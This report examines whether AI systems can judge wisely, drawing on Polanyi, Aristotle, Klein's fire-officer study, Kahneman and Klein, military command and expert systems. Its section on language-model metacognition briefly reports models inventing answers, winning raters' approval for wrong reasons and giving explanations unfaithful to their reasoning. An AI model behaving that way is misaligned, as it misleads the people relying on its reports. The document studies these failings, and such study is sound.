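# Can AI Systems Make Judgements That Humans Would Accept as Wise?

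## Wisdom, judgement and tacit knowledge

Judgement is deciding what to believe or do when no rule settles the matter. Doctors, magistrates, fire officers and military commanders rely on it in their work, and the good ones often cannot explain how they do it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now outscore people on many tests with right and wrong answers, and developers offer them as advisers on decisions that cannot be marked that way. Whether people would accept such a system's judgement as wise depends partly on the system and partly on what they mean by "wise".

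Suppose a river is rising towards a care home with 80 residents on a winter evening. The county's emergency manager has a planning program that ranks options by expected deaths, the number of deaths an event would cause multiplied by its probability. A flood is 10 per cent likely and would kill about 16 people if everyone stayed, so staying means 1.6 expected deaths. Moving 80 frail people at night would kill about one, so the program ranks evacuation first. The manager still hesitates. The road is icing over, and the estimate for the move is based on daytime transfers. Several residents have told the staff that they would rather risk staying in their own beds than spend the night in a school gymnasium. The building has an upper floor and a new forecast is due in two hours, so she could move the ground-floor residents upstairs and wait.

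Her plan may or may not be the better one. A defender of the program can fairly reply that it only needs better inputs, such as the ice, the upper floor and a number for the residents' wishes. But before the program can calculate with these, somebody has to notice that the ice matters tonight and decide how much the residents' wishes should count against a risk of death.

### Knowing more than one can tell

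If a colleague asked the manager why the road worried her, she might say only that it looked wrong. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, built a theory of knowledge around cases like this. His best-known sentence, from a 1966 book, is "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) had already explained how this is possible. A cyclist keeps her balance through many small muscular acts, but she attends to the ride. Polanyi calls her awareness of the ride focal and her awareness of the muscular acts subsidiary, because she relies on them to attend to the ride. She cannot attend to something and rely on it in this way at the same time. A batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball, and a performer who concentrates only on the separate movements of a skill can no longer perform it. People can describe what they attend to, but they describe what they merely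 rely on badly or not at all, because they know it only through its contribution to the whole.

Polanyi extends this from bodily skill to recognition. Textbooks list the symptoms of a disease, but the list is useless to a student who has not learnt to apply it at the bedside. Most people can recognise a familiar face at a glance, but their description of it would fit millions of others. The British police of the time kept a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but even this served only as one clue among several. Polanyi also cites an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated the shock when those syllables appeared, but when asked to identify them, they named the wrong ones.

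Polanyi grants that an observer may find out what the performer cannot say. Motion studies identify some of the movements in a skill, and an experimenter can read out the list of shock syllables. But he denies that such a list amounts to the skill. The learner still has to discover how to put the pieces together, and every instruction leaves a gap that the learner must close. Tacit knowledge, then, is knowledge a person uses but cannot fully put into words. This definition leaves open whether a machine could acquire the same knowledge from examples, which takes separate arguments.

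The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing *that* something is so from knowing *how* to do something, and he attacked the view that knowing how is a form of knowing that. His most famous argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out in several versions, is a regress. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if the agent first considers some truth about how to do it, and considers it intelligently. Considering a truth is also an act that can be done well or badly, so it would need an earlier act of intelligent considering, which would need another before it, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle also argued that no set of truths would turn a poor player into a good one as soon as he heard them.

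Since 2001 a number of philosophers, including Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, have defended the view that Ryle attacked. They answer the regress argument by saying that people can use facts without stopping to consider them, as when someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door. They have had more difficulty with the plainer objection that someone can know the relevant fact and still lack the skill. Suppose an instructor points at a swimmer and truly tells a pupil, "that is a way in which you could swim too". The pupil may believe this and still be unable to swim. Many defenders respond that the pupil has the fact but does not yet grasp it in a practical form. Critics find that notion obscure or suspect that it already assumes know-how. The example matters more than this dispute to anyone trying to collect an expert's judgement, because even the defenders who give this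 response accept that hearing the truth did not teach the pupil to swim. An interviewer who writes down everything an expert can say may therefore still miss much of the expert's judgement.

### Practical wisdom and technical skill

Cycling, diagnosis and swimming are skills, and skills can be used for good or bad purposes. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes skill from practical wisdom (*phronesis*). An art, in his sense, is a reasoned capacity to make things, such as houses or statues, and its purpose is the product. Practical wisdom concerns action, where acting well is itself the purpose. Somebody with practical wisdom deliberates well about what makes a good life in general, whereas a trainer or a physician deliberates about strength or health. In this report, practical wisdom means judging well what matters and what to do in a particular case, including which aims to pursue.

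Aristotle distinguishes art from practical wisdom by comparing deliberate mistakes with accidental ones. A sculptor who spoils a statue on purpose is a better sculptor than one who spoils it by accident, since he could have done it properly. But someone who knowingly does the wrong thing shows less practical wisdom than someone who does it by mistake. By this test, an ambulance crew's ability to carry a frail patient down a staircase is an art, while deciding whether the residents' wish to stay should count at all belongs to practical wisdom.

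Aristotle also explains that such wisdom comes late because it has to deal with particulars, which people come to know only through experience. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, is less likely to restore anyone's health than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. He observes that young people can excel at geometry, but nobody expects them to have practical wisdom. He concludes that the unproved sayings of experienced people deserve as much attention as proofs, because experience "has given them an eye". Aristotle's experienced person resembles Polanyi's diagnostician, but sees what is worth doing as well as what is there.

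Aristotle also distinguishes cleverness from practical wisdom. Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set, and it deserves praise if the goal is noble but is mere smartness if the goal is bad. A program that finds the option with the fewest expected deaths has, at most, cleverness, since a person chose the goal. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and good character, because Aristotle thinks that only a good person sees the right goal. On that view, a machine without a character could not be wise, however good its advice. Someone who disagrees with Aristotle about character can still distinguish choosing a goal from achieving it, and people might accept advice as wise without believing that its source has any character.

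### Strategies, and strategies for managing them

A more recent account, *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024), describes wisdom as a set of mental strategies and does not make good character a core requirement. The paper, by psychologists and computer scientists, starts from what wisdom is for. Nobody would need wisdom if every problem had a correct answer and the necessary information were available. People need it for problems the paper calls intractable, in which the values at stake share no common scale, nobody can list all the possible outcomes, the situation lies far outside past experience, or the process keeps changing while people study it. The care home case has at least the first of these features and probably, because of the icy road, the third.

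People handle such problems with what the group calls object-level strategies, which produce candidate answers. These include rules of thumb ("avoid the worst case"), stories about how events will unfold, and formal tools such as the manager's program. A person has many of these strategies, and they conflict. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both sound advice. So a wise person also needs metacognitive strategies for managing the object-level ones. Metacognition means monitoring and steering one's own thinking, for example by noticing the limits of what one knows. In this account, people use it to obtain the information a strategy needs, to choose which strategy to follow when they conflict, and to check whether the answer makes sense.

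Their main example is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague about a patient. She realises that she does not understand the symptoms (intellectual humility). She asks the colleague, who knows the patient's history better (perspective seeking), considers whether this patient is unusual enough to make the colleague's expertise less relevant (context adaptability), and in the end adopts his view (epistemic deference). A doctor could know as much cardiology as Daphne and do none of these things.

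Johnson and his colleagues argue that AI systems are weak in just this respect, and their argument depends on how engineers build language models. A language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first have the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text, while a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, to reduce the error. They then train it further by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that an automatic check confirms. They measure the result with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models with each other and with people. By autumn 2026 the leading models outscored most people on many benchmarks with checkable answers. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on large language models, lists medical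 diagnosis, legal consulting and scientific discovery among the fields in which the models have driven advances.

The 2024 paper, as revised in May 2025, said that AI systems "particularly struggle with metacognition". It said that models often invented an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and were poor at judging their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. The version that Johnson and colleagues published in a psychology journal in 2026 is more careful. It says that language models have rudimentary metacognition. For example, they can sort mathematical problems by the method that would solve them and, on easier problems, tell whether a step led in the right direction. It now identifies their main weakness as "perspectival" metacognition, which involves weighing several partly incompatible points of view, as Daphne does.

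They give two possible reasons. The first is that training normally scores a model's output but not the reasoning behind it. A model can then win a human judge's approval for the wrong reasons, and it would often imitate a wise person's decisions without the metacognition that produced them. The second is that a model designed to write one token after another, with only the text so far to go on, does not explicitly plan ahead, although some planning does emerge, as when a model prepares a rhyme. If training is the obstacle, developers could reward a model only when it picks both the right strategy and the right answer, but more training will not be enough if the obstacle is the model's design.

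The claim comes from an opinion article, and the studies it cites for the models' failings date from 2024 and 2025, which is old for this technology. In a July 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues find the evidence divided. Some experimenters report behaviour that resembles reflection, while others conclude that models are still far from giving useful judgements of their own confidence. Researchers also use the word "metacognition" loosely, sometimes only to mean asking a model to revise its answer.

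The better measures come from psychology, and they separate two things that are easy to confuse. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Sensitivity is how well confidence distinguishes the correct answers from the wrong ones. A model that gets 70 per cent of questions right and reports 70 per cent confidence every time has perfect calibration and no sensitivity at all, since its confidence gives no hint about which answers to check. Sensitivity also tends to rise with plain ability at the task, so researchers divide one by the other:

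M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

Here d′ measures how well the model does the task, and meta-d′ measures how well its confidence tracks its successes. A ratio near 1 means that the model's confidence is about as informative as its performance allows. These measures require an answer key, and nobody has one for whether the residents' wishes should outweigh the flood risk. Johnson and colleagues concede that such tests do not capture the everyday problems they have in mind. Their claim about perspectival metacognition is plausible, but these measures cannot test it.

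### Three tests of a judgement

When there is no answer key, people may call a judgement good because it turned out well, because it matches what a respected expert would have done, or because the people concerned accept it as wise. Arguments about AI often treat these criteria as one, although they are independent. In the care home example, suppose the county has a retired flood chief whom other professionals respect, and that he would have moved the residents upstairs that night and waited. Each row below describes a different way the evening might have gone.

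| What the manager does, and what follows | Turns out well | Matches the expert | People accept it as wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| She misreads the forecast, thinks there is no danger and leaves everyone downstairs. The river stops short of the door. The families find out and are furious. | Yes | No | No |
| She moves the residents upstairs and waits. The power fails, and two people who depend on oxygen machines die. The families and a public inquiry condemn her. | No | Yes | No |
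| She orders a full evacuation and explains it calmly on local radio. An ambulance leaves the icy road and three residents die. The river never arrives, and the town praises her for taking no chances. | No | No | Yes |

Each test has a weakness. Outcomes depend on luck, so a single good result proves little, and even a long run of results is good only relative to an aim. Aristotle's example is the clever bad man, who calculates correctly, gets what he wanted and has "got for himself a great evil". Testing for agreement with an expert removes the effect of luck, but it repeats the expert's mistakes and assumes that people have picked the right expert. Acceptance is the test closest to the ordinary use of the word "wise", but people can be swayed by how a judgement is delivered, for example by a calm voice on the radio.

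A judgement could pass all three and still rest on bad reasoning. Aristotle notes that a person can arrive at the right act through a false premise, and he refuses to call that good deliberation. For the same reason, Johnson and colleagues want tests of machine wisdom to examine the model's reasoning. They propose giving models detailed social dilemmas, asking for reflections on what to do next, and having human raters score the reflections against fixed criteria. Raters could then identify a model that reached a sensible answer by luck, but not one that had learnt to write the reflections they like. In the same article, Johnson and colleagues report evidence that models' explanations of their reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer.

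## How experienced commanders decide

People, too, often give explanations that do not match how they reached a decision, so an expert asked to describe her method may give a tidy but wrong account. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) instead asked fire officers to go back over difficult incidents moment by moment, and then worked out how the officers had made each decision. The US Army paid for the study, hoping to base automated aids for its own headquarters on what experts know.

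### What the fire officers reported

The team interviewed 26 officers, most of them chiefs, who averaged 23 years of firefighting experience and all had at least 12. The officers described 32 incidents, 29 of them fires. Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then built a timeline and went through it with him, asking what he had noticed at each point, what else he could have done and why he chose as he did.

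The researchers counted a decision point wherever at least two courses had been open, even if the officer had thought of only one. At 127 of the 156 decision points, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what usually works in it. At 11 he had to invent something. He compared options at only 18, or just under 12 per cent (another passage gives the count as 16). Eight of those 18 came from a single fire at an oil pumping station, which burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local officers had fought before. About 78 per cent of the decisions took less than a minute. The officers mostly did not feel that they had been making decisions, although the researchers had expected to hear about hard choices.

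The figure of 12 per cent is uncertain. A few of the incidents were more than five years old, and the team did not formally check whether two people would code an interview in the same way. Officers often could not think of any alternative to what they had done. The interviewers then asked what a foolish novice might have tried, or suggested something themselves, and each decision point they found this way lowered the share that involved comparison. However, the team had looked for deliberate comparison first and considered other descriptions only when they could not find it. They had also picked hard incidents, in which officers should have had the most reason to compare. The officers therefore probably seldom compared options, though the exact share is unknown. The team noticed some errors but did not grade the decisions, so the study does not show how well the officers decided.

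### Recognition and imagination

The team used these interviews to build the recognition-primed decision model, in which an expert recognises a situation as a familiar type and considers one action at a time. An officer arriving at a house fire notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke and the age of the building. He also has goals, such as getting people out, and some idea of what is causing what. Together these match a type of fire he knows, so he can anticipate how it will develop and think of a few actions, starting with the most typical. If the match is good, he takes the first action straight away. If something is unusual, he imagines carrying out the action and looks for problems. He then goes ahead, adjusts the action, or drops it and considers the next one.

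One officer had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging face down from the supports of a road sign. The standard equipment was a harness that fastens from the front. He imagined moving her into position for it and saw that this would endanger both her and his crew, while fastening it from behind would strain her back. He rejected the harness, and then a rescue strap that had the same drawback. He looked for another way to use the strap but found none simple enough to talk his crew through. Finally he remembered ladder belts, which firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders and which are easy to fasten from behind. All this took less than a minute, and he never weighed two options against each other.

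The belt turned out to be a poor choice. Ladder belts are sized to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, so the woman slipped through hers and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. Afterwards the officer realised he could have secured her with a plain rope. He hadn't thought of it during the rescue because firefighters no longer saw rope as a main rescue tool.

Textbooks on decision analysis recommend a different procedure: list the options, score each one against every criterion and pick the one with the highest total. Klein and colleagues argue that this takes too long at a fire, whereas an officer who considers one option at a time always has something ready to do. But because he takes the first option that looks workable, he may miss a better one. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had called settling for a workable option "satisficing", but he had not explained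 how people find one without first searching through many. In the recognition-primed model, their experience brings a workable option to mind.

That experience was hard to trace to particular fires. The interviewers asked specifically about earlier incidents that had come to mind, but found only three decisions that such a memory had influenced. In one, an officer noticed a billboard near the roof of a burning apartment building, remembered another billboard that had fallen in a fire, and ordered the crowd back. Otherwise, the officers had been to so many similar fires that their memories had apparently merged into a general sense of what such fires are like. They relied on past cases they could no longer tell apart, much as Polanyi's diagnostician relies on signs he cannot list.

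### When the situation is unclear

A sound rule such as "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" helps only someone who can tell when a roof is about to collapse. Much of the officers' skill lay in recognizing what was happening, and sometimes they could not tell at first or got it wrong.

Commanders could go and look at the fire, which firefighters call a size-up, but looking takes time. At a fire deep under a restaurant, an officer went down alone to find the flames. The fire then had time to grow while he ran back up several flights of stairs, fetched a hose crew and guided them down. At a burning factory, another officer stopped his inspection as soon as he saw a good place to attack the fire.

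An officer could also work out a sequence of events that explained the cues. One officer called to an apartment building found flames climbing the laundry chute from the basement. He thought he could contain the fire and sent a hose to the second floor. But the fire had already passed the third floor, and then he saw smoke coming from the eaves at the front. He worked out that the flames must have climbed the chute, hit the fourth-floor ceiling and spread along the hall. His main goal therefore changed from putting the fire out to getting people out, and he called for more crews to search the fourth floor and keep the front stairs clear.

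Expectations helped the officers discover when they had misread a fire. When water reaches the seat of a fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. An officer at a plastics factory waited for this change and did not see it, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. His men on the roof reported that one section felt spongy. He went up to check, because any roof can feel spongy to someone inexperienced, and then ordered them off. The researchers add that nobody can describe what a spongy roof feels like, and that firefighters learn to recognize one only by walking on both spongy and firm roofs.

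In one case, an officer led his crew into a burning house, found what looked like the seat of the fire at the back and turned a hose on it. In the model's terms, the cues matched an ordinary house fire, the goal was to put it out, and spraying water on the flames was the typical action. He expected the fire to die down, but the water had less effect than it should have. He backed off and tried again. He also began to notice that the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out. The real fire was in the basement beneath them, and the floor collapsed within a minute of his order.

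The officer put his decision down to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues' explanation is that the heat, noise and effect of water did not go together as they had in the house fires he knew. He noticed that the situation did not fit the type he had assumed, but he had not found the right type and so had no new plan of attack to test in his imagination. Leaving was a sensible response to not knowing what kind of fire it was. Johnson and colleagues would probably count this as intellectual humility, although he experienced it as a feeling of danger and could not have named the reasons for it.

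The explanation is an inference from one man's memory. The case is also memorable because the floor collapsed. An officer who pulls his crew out of a house that stays standing has much less reason to recount it, so interviews about memorable incidents cannot establish how often such feelings are right.

### Which intuitions deserve trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had his own reasons to distrust such feelings. As a young man he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he got to know each candidate and could predict how he would do, but results from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing. Even after seeing these results, he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He spent much of his later career on experiments in which people's intuitive judgements were wrong, while Klein was studying experts whose intuitions seemed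 to be right.

Kahneman and Klein spent several years looking for the source of their disagreement, and in 2009 they published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree*. They accept Simon's view that skilled intuition is simply recognition. A cue in the situation calls up something stored in memory, and that provides the answer. Skilled intuition therefore requires cues worth recognising and a chance to learn them.

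The setting must therefore be a valid environment, one whose cues are reliably linked to what happens next. The expert does not have to know how to name the cues. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections in babies before the blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and identified the signs, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned them into a training program. A stock trader has no such cues, because if public information could predict how a share will do, the price would already reflect it.

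A valid environment can still be highly uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but her skill shows over time because some bets are better than others.

The expert also needs enough practice with quick, clear feedback. Without such practice, she may never learn the signs, even if they exist. Misleading feedback is worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by examining their tongues with his fingers, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions kept coming true.

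He must have felt very confident, but the article concludes that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. A skilled intuition and a guess both come to mind unbidden, as a single answer, and feel the same. Confidence depends largely on how consistent a person's information is, which is different from how good it is. Three reports that agree because they all come from the same unreliable witness can make someone surer than two independent reports that partly conflict. Experts are often good at noticing that something around them is odd, as the officer in the quiet house did, but they are not as good at noticing that one of their own hunches has no basis.

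Kahneman and Klein also warn that professionals can be expert at some parts of their job and not others. An auditor may be expert at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Such people can easily become overconfident in tasks that are close to the ones they have mastered. Weather forecasters and engineers seem less prone to this, perhaps because they get clear feedback and suffer directly when they are wrong. By these standards, the emergency manager's certainty in her hunch that the icy road is dangerous, in the care home example, is weak evidence. How many winter transfers she has handled and whether she found out how the patients fared matter more.

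### From fires to wars

Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. Fires follow the same physics every time, an experienced city officer has been to hundreds of house fires, and the officer can tell from the smoke within a minute whether the water is working. But the officers' skill did not extend to the burning pumping station. Kahneman and Klein give a similar example, a skyscraper fire in which the steel's heat shielding has been unexpectedly damaged.

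They also list warfare, alongside poker, as an environment that is uncertain but highly valid, since the best moves reliably improve the chances of success. They offer no evidence for this, and the comparison is generous to warfare. Poker has fixed rules, and a player can play thousands of hands. Few officers today fight many battles. They may not learn for days whether a decision worked, and they may never learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

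The claim is most plausible for battlefield tactics. Vehicles cross wet ground at much the same speed, and tired soldiers behave in much the same way, from one battle to the next. Exercises also give officers repeated practice and quick feedback. But umpires or a simulation decide who wins an exercise, so officers partly learn what its designers believe about war. Unlike a fire, which can mislead an officer by accident, a real enemy also studies the commander and adapts. Once he knows that the commander treats radio silence as a sign of an attack, he can go silent where he does not plan to attack.

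Experience of one kind of war can also be poor preparation for another. In *Ares & Athena #27*, a 2024 issue of the journal of the British military research centre CHACR, the historian Spencer Jones notes that 138 of the British Army's 157 battalion colonels in 1914 had seen action somewhere in the empire. No other western army had officers with more combat experience. Yet they had gained it in an environment with different regularities, and on the Western Front the army and its generals went through what historians call a learning curve, during which a terrible number of soldiers died.

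Strategy meets the conditions least well. A general who advises a government on whether a campaign will make an enemy negotiate may face that question only once in his career. He may wait years for the answer, and by then many other things will have affected the outcome. His advice is also partly a long-term political forecast, and Kahneman and Klein think such forecasting has practically no validity. They cite a fifteen-year study by Philip Tetlock, which found that highly educated specialists' long-term political forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. A general can read history to make up for the wars he has not fought, but he cannot learn from a book whether his own hunch would have worked.

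A senior commander's intuition about strategy may therefore rest on much less than a fire officer's intuition about whether a floor is safe, and the commander may find this hard to notice. Armies promote officers who have done well at tactics, and each promotion takes them further from the tasks on which they received quick feedback. They can easily keep the confidence they earned on those tasks.

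### Coup d'oeil and the planning staff

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832, used *coup d'oeil*, French for a glance, to mean the rapid grasp of a whole situation and what it requires. Klein and colleagues thought that their fire officers had this ability, because a good option came to them at once. But Rapin, in *Clausewitzian Coup d’Oeil*, reads the term as an extraordinary form of intuition that belongs to the genius in war. Clausewitz separated it from the more general "tact of judgement", and it also differs from what modern writers call strategic intuition. If Rapin is right, we can learn little about *coup d'oeil* in Clausewitz's sense from studies of competent fire officers, though they could still help to explain how an ordinary good commander judges.

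In a modern headquarters, such a commander has a staff that normally develops several courses of action, which are plans that specify which forces do what, where and when. The staff compares them by a standard procedure, and the commander chooses. This is close to the method that the fire officers hardly ever used. For *What Military Commanders do and how they do it* (Sjøgren 2022), a Danish officer interviewed 30 former and serving NATO commanders and senior staff officers about how this procedure fits with professional judgement. He concludes that commanders make the key decisions in the planning process by judgement. They find the procedures and official doctrine useful, but they also think that war calls for surprise, creativity and risk. In their view, a staff left to itself becomes mechanical, focuses on optimisation and control, and moves towards a textbook solution that an enemy could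 predict.

*Entering the war machine* (Sjøgren, 2025), a later article on a multinational NATO headquarters, describes a similar emphasis on processing, or "feeding the beast", at the expense of creative thinking. The interviews are good evidence of how commanders understand their work, but weaker evidence that their judgement is good, because people who have spent their careers in command have an obvious reason to think that command matters. Sjøgren did not test whether plans that followed a commander's judgement did better than those that followed the procedure.

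### Acting on intuition and checking it

The argument for acting on intuition is strongest when time is short. Klein and colleagues cite two experiments in which people trained in analytic methods made better decisions when they had enough time, but the experimenters found no sign that the training helped under time limits. A commander who waits for a full comparison of options may also find that the enemy has moved and the decision is now a different one. The US Army's planning guidance allows for this by letting a commander who is very short of time order the staff to develop a single course of action. The worry about textbook solutions also favours intuition, even when there is plenty of time, because an enemy who has read the doctrine may anticipate them.

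A fire officer's reasons for deciding in seconds do not apply to a headquarters that has two days to plan. The headquarters can easily fit in a check, and a commander cannot tell by introspection whether he needs one. Even when the situation is urgent, a quick judgement can be wrong. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, one of the most technologically advanced ships in the US Navy, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. As a result, the Navy began a research program on decisions under stress.

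Jonathon Riley, a former British lieutenant-general, takes a middle position in the same CHACR issue. He thinks a general can trust his intuition, which he regards as the product of intelligence and experience. But he adds that a wise general still has his staff test the decision against time, space, the environment and the available resources, and then against the enemy in a wargame. This seems right, although Riley's evidence for trusting intuition is weak. He names Patton, Slim and Rommel, whom we remember largely because they won battles. If many generals act on hunches, some will win by luck and look gifted afterwards. Kahneman and Klein make the same point about finance, where lucky people come to believe in a skill they do not have.

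The check can fail if nobody wants to contradict the general. Kahneman and Klein observe that people tend to stop voicing doubts as an organisation commits itself to a plan, and they recommend Klein's technique, the premortem. The leader describes the plan and asks everyone to imagine that it has ended in disaster. They have two minutes to write down why, and then each person reads out reasons, starting with the leader. People find more faults when they assume the plan has failed, and the exercise makes finding faults part of the job. It also draws on the intuition of everyone in the room, which is useful only if they have had enough practice. Reliance on machines could take some of that practice away.

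A premortem on the overpass might have prevented the woman's fall, since somebody could have pointed out that the ladder belt was too big for her. It would have been less likely to lead anyone to the idea of using a rope, because everyone would have been thinking about the belt. To think of the rope, somebody has to set the first plan aside and look for another, as a staff does when it develops several courses of action. A commander who has time for this step but skips it loses a chance to find a better plan.

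## Learning judgement from experts' decisions and from outcomes

By the time of the fire officer interviews, programmers had been trying for about twenty years to build experts' knowledge into machines, mostly by asking experts for their rules. A developer can instead fit a formula to an expert's past decisions, give records of those decisions to a language model, or train a program on outcomes alone.

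### Asking experts for their rules

An expert system is a program that applies rules supplied by human specialists. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s, used several hundred such rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. According to one of them, if a bacterium holds a certain violet stain, is round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence that it is a streptococcus. The doctors attached a number to each conclusion, in this case 0.7, to show how strongly the findings supported it. If a separate rule supported the same conclusion, the program combined the two numbers, x and y, as

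x + y(1 − x)

so 0.7 and 0.4 together gave 0.82. The program worked backwards from a possible diagnosis. It looked for rules that could support the diagnosis, checked their conditions one by one and asked the doctor at the keyboard for any finding it lacked.

In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu and colleagues (1979) asked eight outside specialists to rate treatment plans for ten patients with meningitis, without knowing whether MYCIN or a doctor had written each plan. The specialists rated MYCIN's plans acceptable 65 per cent of the time, and those of five Stanford medical faculty members between 42.5 and 62.5 per cent of the time. Even so, MYCIN never went into routine use.

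Collecting the rules took a lot of work. A programmer interviewed a specialist, wrote down a rule, ran the program on a case and showed the specialist the answer. If the answer was wrong, they looked for the missing condition and tried again. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of the Stanford work, called knowledge acquisition the bottleneck in building these systems. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) adds that organisations can afford to do this for only a small part of their expertise, and that what they write down may be out of date before anyone reads it.

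Experts can't state everything they know, so more interviewers would not have solved the whole problem. A program with the rule "if the roof feels spongy, order the crew off" would still need a firefighter on the roof who could tell when it felt spongy. MYCIN likewise relied on a person to look down the microscope. Interviews about particular cases reveal more of what experts know than requests for general rules, as they did with the neonatal nurses. But that took skilled interviewers, and it worked because other nurses could look for the signs of infection once they were named.

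Language models can now do some of the interviewing. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built a program that tries to find out what a company's data table means, starting with only the table's name and columns. It questions an employee, rewrites its description of the table, scores the description from 0 to 10, lists what is missing and selects the next person to ask. If someone mentions a colleague who may know more, it questions that colleague. In 864 simulated companies, it recovered the complete description 94.9 per cent of the time, sometimes without reaching the one employee who knew everything at the start.

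However, the employees were also language models, and the researchers had given each of them facts to pass on, such as the meaning of a column. The employees could always state these facts. The experiment therefore addresses the common problem of not knowing whom to ask, but it doesn't address Polanyi's problem that the right person may be unable to answer.

### Fitting a formula to the expert's decisions

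Experts who cannot describe their judgement still leave a record of their decisions. In the 1960s psychologists began fitting simple formulas to such records to predict an expert's future decisions. This kind of statistical model is called a model of the judge.

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) explains the idea with a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre, who has to estimate from a telephone call how likely each caller is to die by suicide. If the centre had records of what happened to thousands of callers, a statistician could fit a formula to those outcomes without using the psychologist's estimates. But the centre seldom learns what happened, so it has only his estimates and the facts he based them on, such as the caller's past attempts and whether there is a weapon in the house. A statistician could fit a formula to those estimates instead, but it seems bound to be a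 poor copy of the psychologist.

Goldberg argued that a formula copying a psychologist's judgements could be more accurate than the psychologist. A psychologist who is tired or bored may give two different estimates for the same facts, and this random variation can only make him less accurate. The formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, so it removes the variation while keeping whatever is sound in his general approach, as long as that approach is simple enough for the formula to represent.

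To test this he needed cases with known answers, so he used test results from 861 patients at seven American psychiatric hospitals and clinics who had been diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Each patient had 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire. Using an 11-step scale, 29 clinical psychologists had each rated how psychotic every patient seemed from these scores. Clinicians at the time believed this task depended on subtle patterns among the scores, which made it a hard test for a simple formula.

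For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores:

predicted rating = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + b₁₁X₁₁

Here each X is one of the patient's scores, and a computer chose the weights b that brought the sum as close as possible to that psychologist's ratings. The computer did not use the patients' diagnoses. Goldberg then calculated how well the psychologist's ratings and the formula's results each correlated with the diagnoses, where 0 is guesswork and 1 is perfect agreement.

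The typical psychologist scored 0.28 and the typical model 0.31. The difference was small but consistent. 86 per cent of the models scored higher than the psychologists they were fitted to, and no psychologist beat his model by much. When Goldberg fitted the models to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72 per cent still scored higher. The best psychologist scored 0.39, and the best model 0.43.

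Goldberg removed the noise more effectively by averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists for each patient. The average scored 0.35, more than the typical model, and fitting a formula to it did not raise the score. Averaging cancels individual lapses, as a formula does, and also keeps any subtle knowledge that the psychologists share. The drawback is that 29 people have to rate every patient.

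None of these methods corrects a mistake that all the experts make. If every psychologist at the suicide centre gives too little weight to past attempts, the formula and the average will too. Goldberg's answer key has a similar weakness, because the diagnoses were also made by clinicians, though presumably ones who had met the patients.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

Goldberg's study is part of a larger dispute about whether professionals or formulas make better predictions from the same facts. Most of it concerns formulas fitted to outcomes, which have an obvious advantage over formulas that copy an expert. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons and found none in which the clinicians were clearly better. The psychologist Robyn Dawes looked back 25 years later in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* and gave the example of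 predicting how faculty will rate a graduate student. A formula that combines test scores, grades and ratings of recommendation letters predicts these ratings better than people who are supposed to be skilled at it.

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas. On average the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. They were substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the clinicians were substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In most of the remaining studies the two were about equally accurate. Doctors have fared better in direct comparisons with diagnostic rules. The rules have rarely been superior, and often one side misses fewer cases of the disease only because it raises more false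 alarms.

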